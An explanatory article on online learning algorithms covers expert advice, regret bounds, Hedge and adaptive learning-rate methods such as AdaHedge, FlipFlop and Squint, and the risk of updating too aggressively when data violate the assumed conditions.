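# Online learning algorithms outside their intended conditions, and the risk of updating too aggressively

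## What an online learner assumes about its data

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with prediction in rounds. In each round, a program called the learner makes a prediction, receives the outcome, incurs a loss that measures how bad the prediction was, and updates itself. More commonly, a model is trained once on a fixed set of examples and then used unchanged. Online learners suit tasks where data arrive in a stream, such as forecasting electricity demand, filtering spam, choosing advertisements or predicting the weather.

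People choose the settings of an online learning algorithm with some kind of data in mind. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, written η (eta), which sets how strongly one observation changes the learner. A high learning rate helps the learner recover quickly when the world has changed, but it does harm when a surprising observation was a fluke or came from a faulty sensor. A single observation is rarely enough to tell which of these happened.

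### The protocol and regret

Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I*, describe an online learner in daily use at Météo-France, the French weather service, where it combines several weather models into one temperature forecast. A stripped-down version with two forecasters, A and B, and a single weather station is enough to show the rules. One round goes like this:

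1. A and B each announce a temperature for tomorrow.
2. The learner holds two weights, which are never negative and add up to 1, and announces the weighted average of the two forecasts.
3. The station records the actual temperature.
4. A, B and the learner each incur a loss, for instance the squared error.
5. The learner changes the weights, and the next round starts.

Theorists call A and B experts. The word covers any source of predictions whose advice the learner can weigh, however bad the advice.

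Suppose the weights are equal, A predicts 4 °C, B predicts 8 °C, and the day reaches 8 °C. The learner predicted 6 °C, so its squared error is 4, against 16 for A and 0 for B. Averaging the predictions helped, since the mean of the two experts' losses is 8. The simplest version of the theory ignores this benefit. It assumes losses between 0 and 1 and defines the learner's loss as the weighted average of the experts' losses, $h_t=\sum_k w_{t,k}\,\ell_{t,k}$, where $w_{t,k}$ is the weight of expert $k$ in round $t$ and $\ell_{t,k}$ is its loss.

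No algorithm can guarantee that this number stays small, because A and B may both be hopeless. Theorists therefore measure the learner against its experts. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its own total loss minus the total loss of whichever expert turned out best:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t-\min_k\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,k}$$

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), a textbook, uses a guessing game to explain why a learner is compared with one fixed choice. In each round, a number is drawn at random from the same distribution, and the player's loss is the squared error of their guess. Even a player who knew the distribution could do no better than guess its mean every time, and their expected loss in each round would still be the variance. It therefore makes sense to subtract this unavoidable loss when judging a player. Regret applies the same subtraction without assuming anything about where the numbers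 come from. It is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice or falls below it.

### Three update rules

Follow-the-Leader puts all the weight on the expert with the smallest total loss so far. With $L_{t-1,k}$ for the total loss of expert $k$ before round $t$, it picks

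$$k_t=\arg\min_k L_{t-1,k}$$

and splits the weight equally if several experts tie.

Hedge, or exponential weights, is less abrupt. It gives every expert a share that shrinks exponentially with its total loss:

$$w_{t,k}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1,k}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1,j}}}$$

If η is constant, Hedge can compute the same weights without a record of the past. After each round, it multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_{t,k}}$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. As η goes to zero, the weights stay equal. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) point out in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that Hedge becomes Follow-the-Leader as η goes to infinity, and that Bayes' rule is a special case of Hedge, with η = 1 and each expert's loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome.

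Online gradient descent works on any list of numerical parameters $x$, not only on weights over experts. It computes the gradient $g_t$ of the latest loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and steps the other way:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi(x_t-\eta\,g_t)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the parameter to the nearest permitted point if a step takes it outside the permitted set. In the weather example, the parameter can be A's weight. On the day described above, the gradient of the squared error is 2 × (6 − 8) × (4 − 8) = 16. With η = 0.01, A's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.34. With η = 0.1, the step takes it to −1.1, which is not a valid weight, so the projection sets it to 0.

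### Stochastic and adversarial data

Data are stochastic when every round is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, like repeated throws of the same loaded die. Data are adversarial when the analysis assumes nothing about them, so any guarantee must hold for every possible sequence, including one that an opponent chose to make the learner fail. The term refers to this requirement, whether or not there is an opponent.

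Follow-the-Leader's regret depends heavily on how the data are generated. De Rooij and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most the number of times one expert overtakes another for the lead. If the data are stochastic and one expert is better on average, the lead almost surely changes only finitely many times, so regret stops growing. But if expert A's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while expert B's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, then from the second round on, the expert in the lead always has a loss of 1 in the next round played. Follow-the-Leader's total loss over $T$ rounds is about $T$, while each expert's is about $T/2$, so the regret is about $T/2$.

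With a suitable η, Hedge has regret of at most $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$ on every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, where $K$ is the number of experts. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than order $\sqrt{T}$ on all sequences. *Online Learning Algorithms*, by Cesa-Bianchi and Orabona, proves this with losses decided by fair coin flips, so the proof doesn't need a clever adversary. Neither of two choices is better than the other, but after $T$ flips one will be ahead by about $\sqrt{T}$ through luck, and nobody could have predicted which.

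Weather lies between the two extremes. It has seasons and trends, so the days are not independent draws, but Pfitzner and colleagues consider the adversarial view "too pessimistic" for temperature, since the atmosphere does not respond to forecasts. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also uses weather as its example of an oblivious adversary, one whose moves do not depend on the learner's. Its example of an adaptive adversary is competition with other agents in the stock market. Data can also depend on a learner's actions when no one is trying to defeat it. Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 8*, gives the example of a clothing company that learns from its data that customers want flower-print shirts. The company mass-produces them and makes a fortune, but by the following spring hardly anyone wants one, because the mass production has changed people's taste.

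### What a regret guarantee covers

With two experts and a year of daily forecasts, Hedge's total loss exceeds that of the better expert by at most 11.2, or 0.031 a day on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound holds whatever the weather does, and in practice the learner can do better. Pfitzner and colleagues ran four combination algorithms at 33 French stations on data from March 2020 to September 2023. In the versions designed to compete with the best fixed blend of experts, all four had a root mean square error of 1.24 to 1.25 °C, compared with 1.23 °C for the best fixed blend. The best single expert, chosen in hindsight for each station and lead time, had an error of 1.37 °C, so the algorithms' regret against single experts was negative.

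The guarantee still only limits how much worse the learner does than the best expert. If A and B are both five degrees too warm all winter, every weighted average of them is too, so the learner has no regret but its forecasts are as poor as theirs.

Regret is even less informative when the environment reacts to the learner's actions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) give an example in which one particular first action makes every action lose 1 in each later round, while any other first action makes every later loss 0. A learner that starts with the bad action has zero standard regret, because the alternatives would have lost just as much in each round, even though a different first action would have avoided all the losses. Arora and colleagues therefore propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have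 lost by following a different strategy from the start. They also prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary.

### The intended conditions

An algorithm's intended conditions are the properties its data must have for its guarantee to hold and be useful. Not every algorithm needs all of the following properties, but most need several.

- The losses stay within a known range. The bound for Hedge takes losses between 0 and 1, online gradient descent needs a ceiling on the size of the gradients, and Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, a method for combining AI weather models, assume that every temperature falls inside a known interval. In practice nobody knows the largest future error in advance, and a mere switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every squared error by 3.24.
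- Someone knows the number of rounds. The η behind the bound above is $\sqrt{(8\ln K)/T}$, which contains $T$. In practice a weather service has no planned last day, and where a fixed horizon exists it can be very short, such as the 26 forecasts a year in the task that Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, study.
- The best choice stays the same. Regret as defined above compares the learner with one fixed expert, although other versions allow a changing one. During about ten days one December in Chamonix, in the French Alps, all of Pfitzner and colleagues' experts ran too warm except two that had done badly before, and the weights of those two stayed near zero throughout.
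- Some predictor is nearly right. Certain guarantees become much stronger if one expert has a small total loss, and textbook Bayesian updating assumes that one of its models is true. In practice, as Dhanuka and colleagues report from recent benchmarks, no weather model is even consistently the best across variables, lead times and weather regimes.
- The labels are clean, a label being the recorded outcome. In practice most of the French stations have a measurement uncertainty of 0.5 °C, and a failing sensor or a deliberate falsification can produce far larger errors.
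- The learner sees everything, at once. The protocol reveals the loss of every expert after each round. In practice a spam filter gets users' verdicts only on the mail that it let through, and a service that forecasts weeks ahead issues several forecasts before the outcome of the first is known.

Violating these conditions has different effects. If losses leave the assumed range, or feedback goes missing, the theorem no longer applies. If the best expert changes, or no expert is any good, the theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the learner does about as well as a poor benchmark. If labels are wrong, the guarantee holds for the recorded losses, but those are no longer the losses anyone cares about. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by counting regret only on the clean rounds, without telling the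 learner which rounds those are. If an opponent picks $k$ corrupted rounds, the unavoidable extra regret is of order $k$.

### Aggressive updates

An update is aggressive if it moves the learner far on little evidence. The word isn't always a criticism. De Rooij and colleagues use it to praise their own method, which can exploit easy data "more aggressively" because its learning rate is always higher than that of a close predecessor.

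A single Hedge update shows the range of possible behaviour. Start from equal weights and let A lose 1 while B loses 0. The rule multiplies A's weight by $e^{-\eta}$ and leaves B's alone, so after rescaling A has

$$w_A=\frac{e^{-\eta}}{e^{-\eta}+1}$$

| η | A's weight after one such day | Such days in a row until A's weight is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 3 |
| ∞ (Follow-the-Leader) | 0 | 1 |

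After one bad day, A loses a twentieth of its weight at η = 0.1 and nearly half at η = 1. If the thermometer was faulty that day, the learners with larger rates have sharply reduced A's influence for no good reason. But if A's model did break, the learner with η = 0.1 will keep mixing A's bad forecasts into its own for weeks.

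## Learning rates set from the data

Hedge's worst-case regret bound, $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$, holds when the learning rate is $\sqrt{(8\ln K)/T}$. This safe rate protects the learner against the worst possible sequence of losses, but it increases regret on easy sequences. Take two experts, one that loses 0 in every round and one that loses 1. A single round is enough to tell them apart, so Follow-the-Leader has a total regret of 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds the safe rate is 0.0745, so Hedge moves its weight to the better expert slowly and ends with a regret of about 9.6, roughly half the worst-case bound of 18.6. A longer run doesn't help, because the safe rate is lower for a larger $T$. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, prove that on data like these, Hedge with a constant rate of this kind has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

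De Rooij and colleagues explain why using a second copy of Hedge to combine a safe algorithm with a bold one fails to preserve the smaller of their regrets. The second Hedge treats the two algorithms as experts. The regret of the combination is at most the smaller of the two regrets plus the overhead of the second Hedge, which can be of order $\sqrt{T}$. If the best expert loses about 0.5 a round, both algorithms have total losses near $T/2$, even if one of them has almost no regret, and the guarantee for the second Hedge is weakest at losses of that size. The overhead is then much larger than the small regret that the combination was meant to preserve.

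*The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* (Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu, 2024) gives a similar example with random bits that equal 1 a tenth of the time. Follow-the-Leader's regret on these bits stays constant while its total loss keeps growing, so a combination of algorithms that comes close to the smaller total loss can still have many times the smaller regret. Alternating between the two algorithms is also risky, because regret can fall as well as rise, and a learner might use each algorithm in exactly the rounds where the other does better.

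### AdaHedge

De Rooij and colleagues instead set the rate from a quantity that the learner can compute after every round and that never goes down. It starts from the mix loss, a smoothed version of Hedge's loss $h_t$:

$$m_t=-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_k w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{t,k}}$$

The difference $\delta_t=h_t-m_t$ is the mixability gap. For losses between 0 and 1 it lies between 0 and 1 as well. If $\Delta_T$ is the sum of the gaps over $T$ rounds, Hedge with a fixed rate satisfies

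$$R_T\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\Delta_T$$

The first term is the price of learning slowly, and the second is the price of reacting to noise. The safe rate comes from replacing every gap by an upper limit, $\eta/8$, and balancing the two terms. AdaHedge balances them using the gaps that actually occurred:

$$\eta_t=\frac{\ln K}{\Delta_{t-1}}$$

Each round has four steps.

1. The learner divides $\ln K$ by the accumulated gap to get η. Before the first round the gap is zero, so η is infinite.
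2. It computes all the weights afresh from the experts' total losses, using the new η.
3. It incurs the Hedge loss and computes the mix loss.
4. It adds the difference to the accumulated gap.

Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and A loses 1 in the first round while B loses 0. Hedge loses 0.5 and the mix loss is 0, so the gap is 0.5. The next rate, η, is therefore $\ln 2/0.5=1.39$, which gives A a weight of 0.2. If A loses again in the second round, that adds only 0.08 to the gap and η drops to 1.19. If B loses instead, that adds 0.14 and η drops to 1.08. The rate falls more when the expert with the larger weight loses.

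The gap is small when the experts' losses are nearly equal, and also when one expert has nearly all the weight. On easy data the weights soon concentrate, the gap stops growing and η stays high. De Rooij and colleagues prove that AdaHedge's regret is at most $2\Delta_T$, and that for losses between 0 and 1 it also satisfies

$$R_T\le 2\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T-L^*)}{T}\ln K}+\frac{16}{3}\ln K+2$$

where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best expert. The bound is smallest when the best expert loses almost nothing or almost everything. In the middle, at $L^*=T/2$, it comes to 32 for two experts and 1,000 rounds, against 18.6 for the safe rate. That is the price of not needing to know $T$ or anything else about the data in advance. Nor does the learner need the range of the losses, since multiplying them all by a constant leaves AdaHedge's weights unchanged.

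AdaHedge can end up treating easy data as hard because of what de Rooij and colleagues call a "nasty feedback loop". A few difficult early rounds enlarge the accumulated gap, which lowers η. The lower η spreads the weights more evenly, so later rounds produce larger gaps and η falls further.

### FlipFlop

To break the loop, de Rooij and colleagues built FlipFlop, which alternates between Follow-the-Leader and AdaHedge and keeps a separate total of the mixability gap for each. It starts with Follow-the-Leader, switches to AdaHedge once Follow-the-Leader's total exceeds 1.91 times AdaHedge's, and switches back once AdaHedge's total exceeds 1.24 times Follow-the-Leader's. Both rules compute the weights from the losses in all rounds so far, so switching does not discard any data.

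This succeeds where the second Hedge failed because FlipFlop never compares total losses. For Follow-the-Leader the accumulated gap equals the regret exactly, and for AdaHedge it limits the regret to within a factor of two. Keeping the two totals in proportion therefore keeps the regret in proportion to the better of the two guarantees:

$$R_T^{\text{FlipFlop}}\le 5.64\,R_T^{\text{FTL}}+4.64$$

$$R_T^{\text{FlipFlop}}\le 5.64\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T-L^*)}{T}\ln K}+35.53\ln K+7.78\sqrt{\ln K}+7.54$$

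If Follow-the-Leader has a regret of 0.5, FlipFlop's regret is at most 7.5, however long the run. But for two experts, 1,000 rounds and $L^*=500$, FlipFlop's other bound is 113, more than three times AdaHedge's bound. The factor of 5.64 applies to AdaHedge's bound, not its actual regret, so FlipFlop can do much worse than AdaHedge on data where AdaHedge's regret is below its bound.

Banerjee and colleagues later found a simpler rule with a smaller factor. Their method, SMART, plays Follow-the-Leader and tracks its total regret, which never falls. When the total reaches a threshold, SMART switches permanently to a worst-case algorithm, which starts afresh. This is like a skier renting equipment until the total rent is about what buying would have cost. With a randomly chosen threshold, the expected regret is at most 1.58 times the smaller of Follow-the-Leader's regret and the worst-case guarantee,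 plus 1. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1.43 on every sequence. FlipFlop still has one advantage over this basic version of SMART, because its second bound shrinks when the best expert's loss is small.

### Four simulations

De Rooij and colleagues tested the algorithms on four artificial sequences, each with two experts and 1,000 rounds. They set the first round by hand. In each later round, one expert lost 1 and the other lost 0. They chose which expert lost so that the better expert's lead stayed within 1 of a target. The sequences differ mainly in how fast that target grows.

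Besides AdaHedge, FlipFlop and Follow-the-Leader, they ran Hedge with η = 1 and with the safe rate of 0.0745 ("safe Hedge" in the table), an algorithm by Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale with a rate fixed in advance, and NormalHedge, which has no learning rate to tune.

| Target for the lead after $t$ rounds | Rate that won | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Hazan and Kale's algorithm, safe Hedge, AdaHedge | Follow-the-Leader, Hedge with η = 1 |
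| 1.5 | Infinite | Follow-the-Leader, FlipFlop, NormalHedge | Hedge with η = 1; regret also kept growing for safe Hedge, AdaHedge and Hazan and Kale's algorithm |
| $t^{0.4}$ | High | Follow-the-Leader, Hedge with η = 1, FlipFlop, NormalHedge | Safe Hedge, AdaHedge, Hazan and Kale's algorithm |
| $t^{0.6}$ | The higher the better | Follow-the-Leader, Hedge with η = 1, FlipFlop, NormalHedge, AdaHedge | Safe Hedge, Hazan and Kale's algorithm |

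A target of 0 produces alternating losses, on which Follow-the-Leader's regret reaches about 500. Hedge with η = 1 always has 62% of its weight on the expert about to lose, for a total regret of about 123. The safe learning rate cuts this to about 10, and rates below 0.01 make it negligible. Hazan and Kale's algorithm did best only because a loose constant in its theory gives it a very low rate. FlipFlop's regret rose steeply whenever it was following the leader, but those periods were short and its total regret stayed within a constant factor of AdaHedge's. NormalHedge's regret was acceptable but relatively large, and de Rooij and colleagues could not explain why.

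With a target of 1.5, the losses still alternate, but one expert stays ahead from the first round on. Follow-the-Leader has a regret of 0.5, and FlipFlop settles on it permanently. Hedge with η = 1 has a regret of about 75, because its weights swing every round and never settle on the better expert. A much lower rate avoids most of the swings and an infinite rate avoids all of them, so here a compromise between cautious and aggressive updating does worse than either.

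AdaHedge's learning rate, η, fell too low when the target for the better expert's lead was $t^{0.4}$. After 1,000 rounds the experts had lost 508 and 492, a lead of 16. As long as the weights stay nearly even and the experts keep disagreeing, η falls roughly as $2\sqrt{(\ln K)/t}$. The weights depend on the lead multiplied by η, and this product shrinks roughly as $t^{0.4}/t^{0.5}$. By this rough calculation, the worse expert would still have about 30% of the weight at round 1,000. Any fixed rate would eventually concentrate the weights on the better expert, although a very low one would need far more than 1,000 rounds.

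When the target was $t^{0.6}$, the losses were 532 and 468. The lead now grew faster than the rate fell, so AdaHedge's weights concentrated on the better expert and its regret levelled off. FlipFlop is the only algorithm with a proof that covers all four cases. However, these cases have two experts and deterministic losses, which makes them very different from a weather service's data.

### Trying a whole range of rates

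FlipFlop chooses between AdaHedge's rate and an infinite rate, but the best rate sometimes lies in between. *Learning the Learning Rate for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Koolen, van Erven and Grünwald, 2014) constructs data on which Hedge with an intermediate rate has much less regret than either AdaHedge or Follow-the-Leader. The paper's algorithm, LLR, tries a grid of rates. With two experts the grid is ∞, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and with more experts the steps are finer.

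Each rate has an account, which records the mixability gap from the rounds in which LLR used that rate, divided by an importance weight fixed in advance. AdaHedge's rule has an account too. All the accounts share one budget, and LLR works through them as follows:

1. It uses the first rate on the grid whose account is still within the budget, and stays with it until the account goes over.
2. It moves on to the next rate, skipping any that are no higher than AdaHedge's current one.
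3. When all those accounts are over budget, it uses AdaHedge's rule until that account goes over too.
4. It raises the budget by a fixed factor and starts again from the top.

A rate that suits the data adds little to its running total each round, so LLR uses it for a long time, while a bad rate soon reaches its allotted total. LLR uses only one rate in each round, so it runs as fast as ordinary Hedge.

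Koolen and colleagues prove that LLR's regret is at most a certain multiple of the regret of Hedge with any fixed rate η between AdaHedge's rate and 1. This multiple grows with $\ln K$ and slightly faster than $\ln(1/\eta)$. With two experts and η = 0.1, the formula in their theorem gives a multiple of at least 540, whatever the algorithm's parameters, so the theorem shows how regret scales but is little help in predicting it for a run of ordinary length. Their constructed example, where LLR had significantly less regret than AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader, is better practical evidence.

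Squint averages over learning rates instead of trying them in turn. Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, give each expert $k$ the weight

$$w_k\propto\pi(k)\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\!\left[\eta\,e^{\eta R_k-\eta^2V_k}\right]$$

Here $\pi(k)$ is the expert's starting weight, $R_k$ is the learner's regret against that expert so far, and $V_k$ is the sum of the squared differences between their losses in each round. The average runs over learning rates η from 0 to ½. The term with $V_k$ penalises erratic experts. If an expert beat the learner by 0.5 in each of 20 rounds, then $R_k=10$, $V_k=5$, and the exponential reaches 43 at η = 0.5. If the expert instead beat the learner by 0.5 in 60 rounds and lost to it by 0.5 in 40, $R_k$ is still 10, but $V_k=25$, and the exponential peaks at 2.7, at η = 0.2. Squint therefore responds much more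 strongly to a steady advantage than to an equally large one that could be luck.

Its regret against any group of experts, averaged over the group, is of order

$$\sqrt{V\,(\ln\ln T-\ln\pi)}$$

where $V$ is the group's average $V_k$ and $\pi$ is its share of the starting weight. If the weights settle on a clearly superior expert, $V$ stops growing and so does the regret. If a quarter of 1,000 equally weighted experts are good, $-\ln\pi$ is 1.4, instead of the 6.9 for a single expert. The price of not knowing the right rate is the $\ln\ln T$, which is only 3 after a billion rounds.

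*MetaGrad* (Van Erven, Koolen and van der Hoeven, 2021) extends the idea to learners with numerical parameters and convex losses, the setting of online gradient descent. (A loss is convex if its graph, between any two points, never rises above the straight line joining them.) It runs one copy of a basic learner for each learning rate on a grid, and a controller weights the copies by their performance. It needs at most 30 copies for a billion rounds. All the copies use the gradient at the controller's prediction, so the program computes only one gradient per round. The regret over $T$ rounds is never worse than order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from a $\ln\ln T$ factor, and it grows only logarithmically on several kinds of easy problem, such as those where the loss function never changes.

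Van Erven, Koolen and van der Hoeven tested MetaGrad on 17 real classification and regression data sets against online gradient descent and AdaGrad, a popular variant that adjusts the step size to the gradients seen so far. The full version beat both in all but one of the experiments, but its computing time per round grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large models. A faster version that treats each parameter separately did well in most of the experiments.

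### Plain Hedge with a falling rate

Mourtada and Gaïffas asked whether stochastic data need any of this machinery. They studied Hedge with the rate

$$\eta_t=2\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{t}}$$

which depends on the round number $t$ and ignores the losses. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ on every sequence. If the data are stochastic and the best expert's mean loss is lower than every other's by at least a margin μ, they prove for three or more experts that the expected regret against the best expert is also at most

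$$\frac{4\ln K+25}{\mu}$$

however long the run. They show as well that no algorithm can improve on the order of $(\ln K)/\mu$.

The proof splits the run into two phases. For roughly the first $(\ln K)/\mu^2$ rounds, random variation can still obscure which expert is best, and the worst-case bound limits regret to order $(\ln K)/\mu$. After that, the best expert's lead grows in proportion to $t$ while η falls only as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Their product keeps growing, so the other experts' weights shrink fast enough for the total remaining regret to stay finite. AdaHedge's failure in the simulation does not contradict this, because the lead there was only $t^{0.4}$, far smaller than independent draws with a fixed margin would produce. A rate falling as $1/\sqrt{t}$ would have failed there too.

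A constant rate has no such guarantee, even when $T$ is known. With one expert that always loses 0 and another that always loses 1, regret over 1,000 rounds is about 1.1 with the falling rate and 9.6 with the safe constant rate. The doubling trick, the usual remedy for an unknown horizon, restarts Hedge with a lower constant rate at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each restart discards everything learned so far, and Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the regret on these two experts is again of order $\sqrt{T}$.

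In one simulation, one of ten experts had a mean loss of 0.3, two had 0.4 and seven had 0.5. Averaged over 50 trials, Hedge with a falling learning rate did nearly as well as AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader, while Hedge with a constant rate and Hedge with restarts did clearly worse. In another simulation, the first 80 or so rounds were deceptive, and after that one expert was plainly better. Follow-the-Leader accumulated regret during the deceptive rounds, while the constant-rate and restarting versions of Hedge accumulated it afterwards.

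With ten experts and a margin of 0.1, the theorem limits the regret to 342, which is higher than the ordinary worst-case bound for roughly the first 50,000 rounds. The factor 2 in the rate also comes from worst-case analysis. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting that uses both Hedge and AdaHedge, notes that this factor may be conservative on non-adversarial data.

Adaptive methods also keep an advantage on some stochastic data. Suppose two experts nearly always agree, but one is slightly better. The difference between their losses contains little noise, so a high rate could separate them quickly and safely, while the falling rate takes a long time. Mourtada and Gaïffas construct such a case, in which the falling rate's regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, while the regret of methods with guarantees like Squint's stays at order $\ln K$. AdaHedge also did better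 than the falling rate in their simulation where the best expert had a mean loss of 0.04.

### Between stochastic and adversarial data

Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, model data between the stochastic and adversarial extremes. In each round, an adversary picks a probability distribution from a set unknown to the learner, and the observation is drawn at random from that distribution. The data are stochastic if the set contains only one distribution and adversarial if it contains all of them. An example in between is data from a few fixed sources, with an adversary choosing which source comes next.

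Let $K_0$ be the number of experts that could be best on average in some round, and let μ now be the smallest margin by which any other expert falls short. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over long runs, the best achievable regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T\ln K_0}+\frac{\ln K}{\mu}$$

The falling rate of Mourtada and Gaïffas achieves this at both extremes but not in between. With two or more contenders and a large enough total number of experts, its regret can be of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, as if every expert were a contender. Other schedules that depend only on $t$ do no better overall. A schedule chosen without knowing $K_0$ can adapt to it, but its regret then has a worse dependence on $K_0$ than the optimum. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that AdaHedge has the same shortcoming, since its rate would nearly match the fixed schedule on their difficult data.

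Their own algorithm, Meta-CARE, achieves the best order of regret for every $K_0$ without needing $K_0$ as an input. It uses Hedge to combine two algorithms. One sets its learning rate according to how concentrated the current weights are, which reflects how many experts are still in contention. The other is Hedge with the falling rate. The size of the gain depends on $K$ and $K_0$. With 1,000 experts and two contenders, $\sqrt{\ln K}$ is about three times $\sqrt{\ln K_0}$. A threefold improvement is worth having, but it is much smaller than the difference between regret that grows and regret that stops growing.

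For learners with numerical parameters, Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, measure directly how far the data are from either extreme. Their bound on expected regret is of order

$$D(\bar\sigma+\bar\Sigma)\sqrt{T}+LD^2$$

where $D$ is the width of the permitted set, $\bar\sigma$ is the typical noise in the gradients, $\bar\Sigma$ is the typical change in the expected gradient from one round to the next, and $L$ limits how sharply the expected loss can curve. Independent draws from one distribution make $\bar\Sigma$ zero, and a noiseless opponent makes $\bar\sigma$ zero. Slow drift lies in between and adds only a little regret. Sachs and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in order of magnitude at any mixture of noise and change.

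### Rare large losses and trusted baselines

Most of these guarantees assume losses between 0 and 1. AdaHedge and related methods don't need to know the range, but their bounds then contain an extra term proportional to the largest loss, which theorists usually dismiss as minor. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, show that this term can exceed the rest of the bound. Suppose there are ten experts and 1,000 rounds, and each loss has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a shock of size 100. The squared shock averages only 1 per loss, yet a typical run contains a shock. With $K$ experts and $T$ rounds, the extra term can reach order $\sqrt{KT}$, while the main term grows as $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Their algorithms limit each expert's loss to the range already seen and skip some updates. This removes the extra term and keeps regret small on stochastic data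 with a clear best expert.

A learner may also have a baseline strategy that it must not fall far behind, such as a standard medical treatment. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reports that earlier algorithms that do well on both stochastic and adversarial data can still lose order $\sqrt{T}$ to such a baseline. The paper's algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, starts close to the baseline and keeps an estimate of how much regret the baseline would cause. Each time the observed regret passes the estimate, the algorithm doubles the estimate and mixes in more of Hedge's advice.

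Hu and colleagues prove that the regret against the baseline is of order $(\ln T)^2$ on all the data they consider, which excludes opponents that react too strongly to the learner's moves. The usual adversarial and stochastic guarantees also hold, with an extra factor of $(\ln T)^2$. After 10,000 rounds, $(\ln T)^2$ is 85 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, so the protection for the baseline becomes clearly useful only in much longer runs.

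## Multiplicative updates: fast selection and lost alternatives

Hedge multiplies its weights by factors, while online gradient descent adds to or subtracts from its parameters. This difference can matter as much as the learning rate. A multiplicative update can pick one useful source out of thousands within a few rounds, but it shrinks the weights of all the others just as fast.

### Two updates from one principle

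Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, derive both kinds of update from the same compromise. The learner should do better if the latest example came up again, but it should also keep what it learned from earlier examples, and its weights are the only record of that. If $w$ stands for the old weights and $w'$ for the new ones, the learner looks for the $w'$ that minimises

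$$d(w',w)+\eta\,L(w')$$

Here $L(w')$ is the loss that the new weights would have had on the latest example, and $d$ measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. The learning rate η sets how much reducing that loss matters relative to staying close to the old weights. For noisy data, Kivinen and Warmuth advise a small η, so that one example cannot change the weights radically.

Finding the exact minimum is usually hard, so the derivation uses a linear approximation of the loss at the old weights. The loss then affects the update only through its gradient $g$ at those weights, and the form of the update depends on the choice of distance.

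With half the squared distance, $\frac12\sum_i(w'_i-w_i)^2$, setting the derivative to zero gives $w'_i=w_i-\eta g_i$, which is online gradient descent.

The other choice is relative entropy, which applies to weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$d(w',w)=\sum_i w'_i\ln\frac{w'_i}{w_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets of weights are the same and positive otherwise. Minimising with this distance, while keeping the sum of the weights at 1, gives

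$$w'_i=\frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta g_j}}$$

Kivinen and Warmuth call this algorithm exponentiated gradient, or EG. If the loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, each component of the gradient is one expert's loss, so EG is the same algorithm as Hedge.

Relative entropy is not symmetric, and by this measure abandoning an expert is a smaller step than reinstating it. This hints at the problem with multiplicative updates. Suppose two experts have equal weights and one weight drops to 0.000045. The relative entropy of that step is 0.69, but the step back to equal weights has a relative entropy of 4.31. If the weight drops to 0, the step down still measures 0.69, while the step back is infinite.

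The choice of η involves a familiar trade-off. A blog post, *Exponentiated Gradient*, gives a convenient form of the guarantee for squared loss and features that are 0 or 1. If some fixed mix of the features has total loss $L^*$, EG's total loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{2-\eta}L^*+\frac{d}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the relative entropy between that mix and the starting weights. With 10,000 features and equal starting weights, $d$ is at most 9.2. If a perfect mix exists, the bound is 9.2 at η = 1 and 92 at η = 0.1. But if the best mix has a loss of 1,000, the bound is about 2,009 at η = 1 and 1,145 at η = 0.1.

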